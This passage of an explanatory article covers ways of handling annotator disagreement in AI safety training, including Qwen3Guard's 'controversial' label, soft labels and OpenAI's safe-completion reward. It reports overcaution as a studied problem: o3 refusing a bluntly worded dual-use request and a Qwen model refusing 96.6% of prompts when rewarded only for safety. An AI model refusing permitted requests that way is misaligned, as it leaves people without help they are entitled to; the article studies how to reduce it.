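| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
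| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

WinoGrande's labels were carefully checked, so even the hard-to-learn third probably contained few errors. Safety data may contain more. The model also needed a small share of easy examples. It did no better than chance when trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data, but it learned successfully when easy examples replaced a tenth of that set.

### How Qwen3Guard finds controversial texts

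Developers can also keep doubtful texts and give them their own label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how Alibaba's Qwen team chose which texts to label controversial. The team had noticed that the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affects how a classifier treats borderline texts. When they doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier changed its label for some of these texts from unsafe to safe.

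If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a text a probability p of harm, its odds are p / (1 − p). Doubling the number of safe examples would halve those odds for a well-calibrated classifier. A text with p = 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which would fall to 0.75, or a probability of 0.43, so the classifier would now label it safe. Doubling the unsafe examples instead would double the odds. The two classifiers would disagree about every text with p between 1/3 and 2/3.

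To create the "controversial" label, the Qwen team split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't trained on, and the team marked a text controversial when the two classifiers disagreed.

The team probably swapped the names of the two classifiers. They call the one trained with extra safe examples "Strict" and write that it tends to predict unsafe, although they had just found that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive. The error doesn't affect which texts are labelled controversial, because any disagreement between the classifiers counts, whichever is stricter. It also doesn't affect the finished model's strict and loose modes, which count controversial texts as unsafe and safe respectively.

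The range from 1/3 to 2/3 is almost the same as the one Ferrao and colleagues used, where more than a quarter of the labels changed. "Controversial" may therefore include labelling errors and texts that are difficult for these classifiers, as well as texts that people would dispute. The team later used a larger model to correct some of the errors.

The table compares a 4-billion-parameter classifier trained with and without the controversial label, before those corrections. The scores are F1 for detecting harmful prompts, and the averages are over seven tests.

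| Test | No controversial label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average of all seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Neither mode beats the ordinary classifier on average. The team's headline scores use the better mode for each test, which raises the average to 89.4. The third label therefore let the classifier fit different policies but didn't make it better at finding a single boundary. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation use more permissive standards, while Aegis is stricter. An operator who knows which standard applies could get most of this benefit, although the team chose the modes after seeing the test scores. For responses, though, strict mode alone averaged 83.1, compared with 82.2 without the third label.

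### Dropping, relabelling or softening the label

Suppose six out of ten annotators call a request harmful. Dropping the request avoids training on a wrong label, but also removes an example from the region where the classifier most needs them. In WinoGrande, training on the third of examples with the highest confidence gave worse results than training on a random third. Dropping an example makes most sense when nobody can work out what the text means. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11% of their annotations, mainly because annotators had flagged the prompts as nonsensical, repeated or too unclear to label.

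Relabelling works well for careless mistakes, as it did in retrieval when the judge was good enough. It can also resolve disagreements caused by gaps in the policy if the developer first decides the rule and then applies it to every similar text, but it can't settle disputes about values.

A soft label keeps the split by using 0.6 as the target instead of 1. The cross-entropy loss becomes:

loss = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

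With a soft label of 0.6, the push on the score is 0.6 − p, where p is the classifier's predicted probability of harm. If p is 0.9, a hard label of "harmful" would push the score up with a weight of 0.1, while the soft label pushes it down with a weight of 0.3. The loss is lowest when p = 0.6, so the classifier learns to be uncertain where people disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an earlier survey which found that soft labels generally make a model's predicted probabilities more accurate.

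Soft labels need enough annotators to measure the split. With five annotators and a true share of 0.6, the standard error is 0.22, so the target could easily come out as 0.4 or 0.8. With 100 annotators, the standard error falls to 0.05. Soft labels also count careless mistakes as sincere opinions, so developers should remove those mistakes first.

Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement in preference training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Keeping every rating has a similar effect to using a soft label, because conflicting ratings partly cancel out. But some of the gain could come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for the 1,761 responses and a majority vote would leave about a third as many examples.

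Soft labels suit classifiers better than chat models. When a classifier gives a text a score of 0.6, an operator can decide what to do with it, for example send it to a human reviewer. A chat model trained to refuse a request with probability 0.6 would answer it four times out of ten. A third label has the same limitation unless the developer gives the chat model a third kind of response.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

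OpenAI's safe-completion training adds an alternative to fully complying or refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model only to comply or refuse works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In their example, two requests ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the slightly blunter one.

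Safe-completion training begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A refusal can earn some credit for helpfulness if it gives a reason and offers something useful. The table applies the formula to the appraisal request, using invented scores.

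| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for opening the cabinet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How to ask for a copy of one's appraisals | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The best response is the same whether annotators consider the request harmful or acceptable, so they don't need to agree on that for training. Disagreement about the response also matters less when graders give it a safety score instead of a yes-or-no label. If one grader scores a borderline response 0.4 and another scores it 0.6, the reward changes only moderately, whereas a different yes-or-no label could change it from zero to full credit.

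OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training method. The safe-completion version responded more safely to dual-use prompts and about as safely to benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

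That scale favours safe completions, because a bare refusal automatically scores 1, while safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. The increase on malicious prompts therefore partly reflects the response style that the training rewards. The smaller gains on benign and dual-use prompts are better evidence of usefulness, although the researchers don't report separately how often benign requests got a complete answer.

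OpenAI also used safe-completion training in GPT-5, released in 2025. GPT-5's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is a fairer test of safe-completion training. In that experiment, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one on the biological prompts and about half a point more helpful.

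Human reviewers reached similar conclusions without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared the controlled models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

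The reward needs to cover helpfulness as well as safety. When the Qwen team rewarded Qwen3-4B only for responses their classifier rated safe, the model refused 96.6% of test prompts. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals reduced this to 5.3%. WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the responses safe, but a larger judge model rated 86.5% safe.

Safe completion works best when a response can be more or less detailed, as with technical information. It is harder to apply to a request for one-sided political persuasion, because some annotators might consider a balanced summary the right answer and others an evasion. They would then disagree about the response instead of the request. The Qwen team found that existing datasets and classifiers are more consistent in how they label responses than prompts, which suggests that judging responses would reduce disagreement but not remove it.
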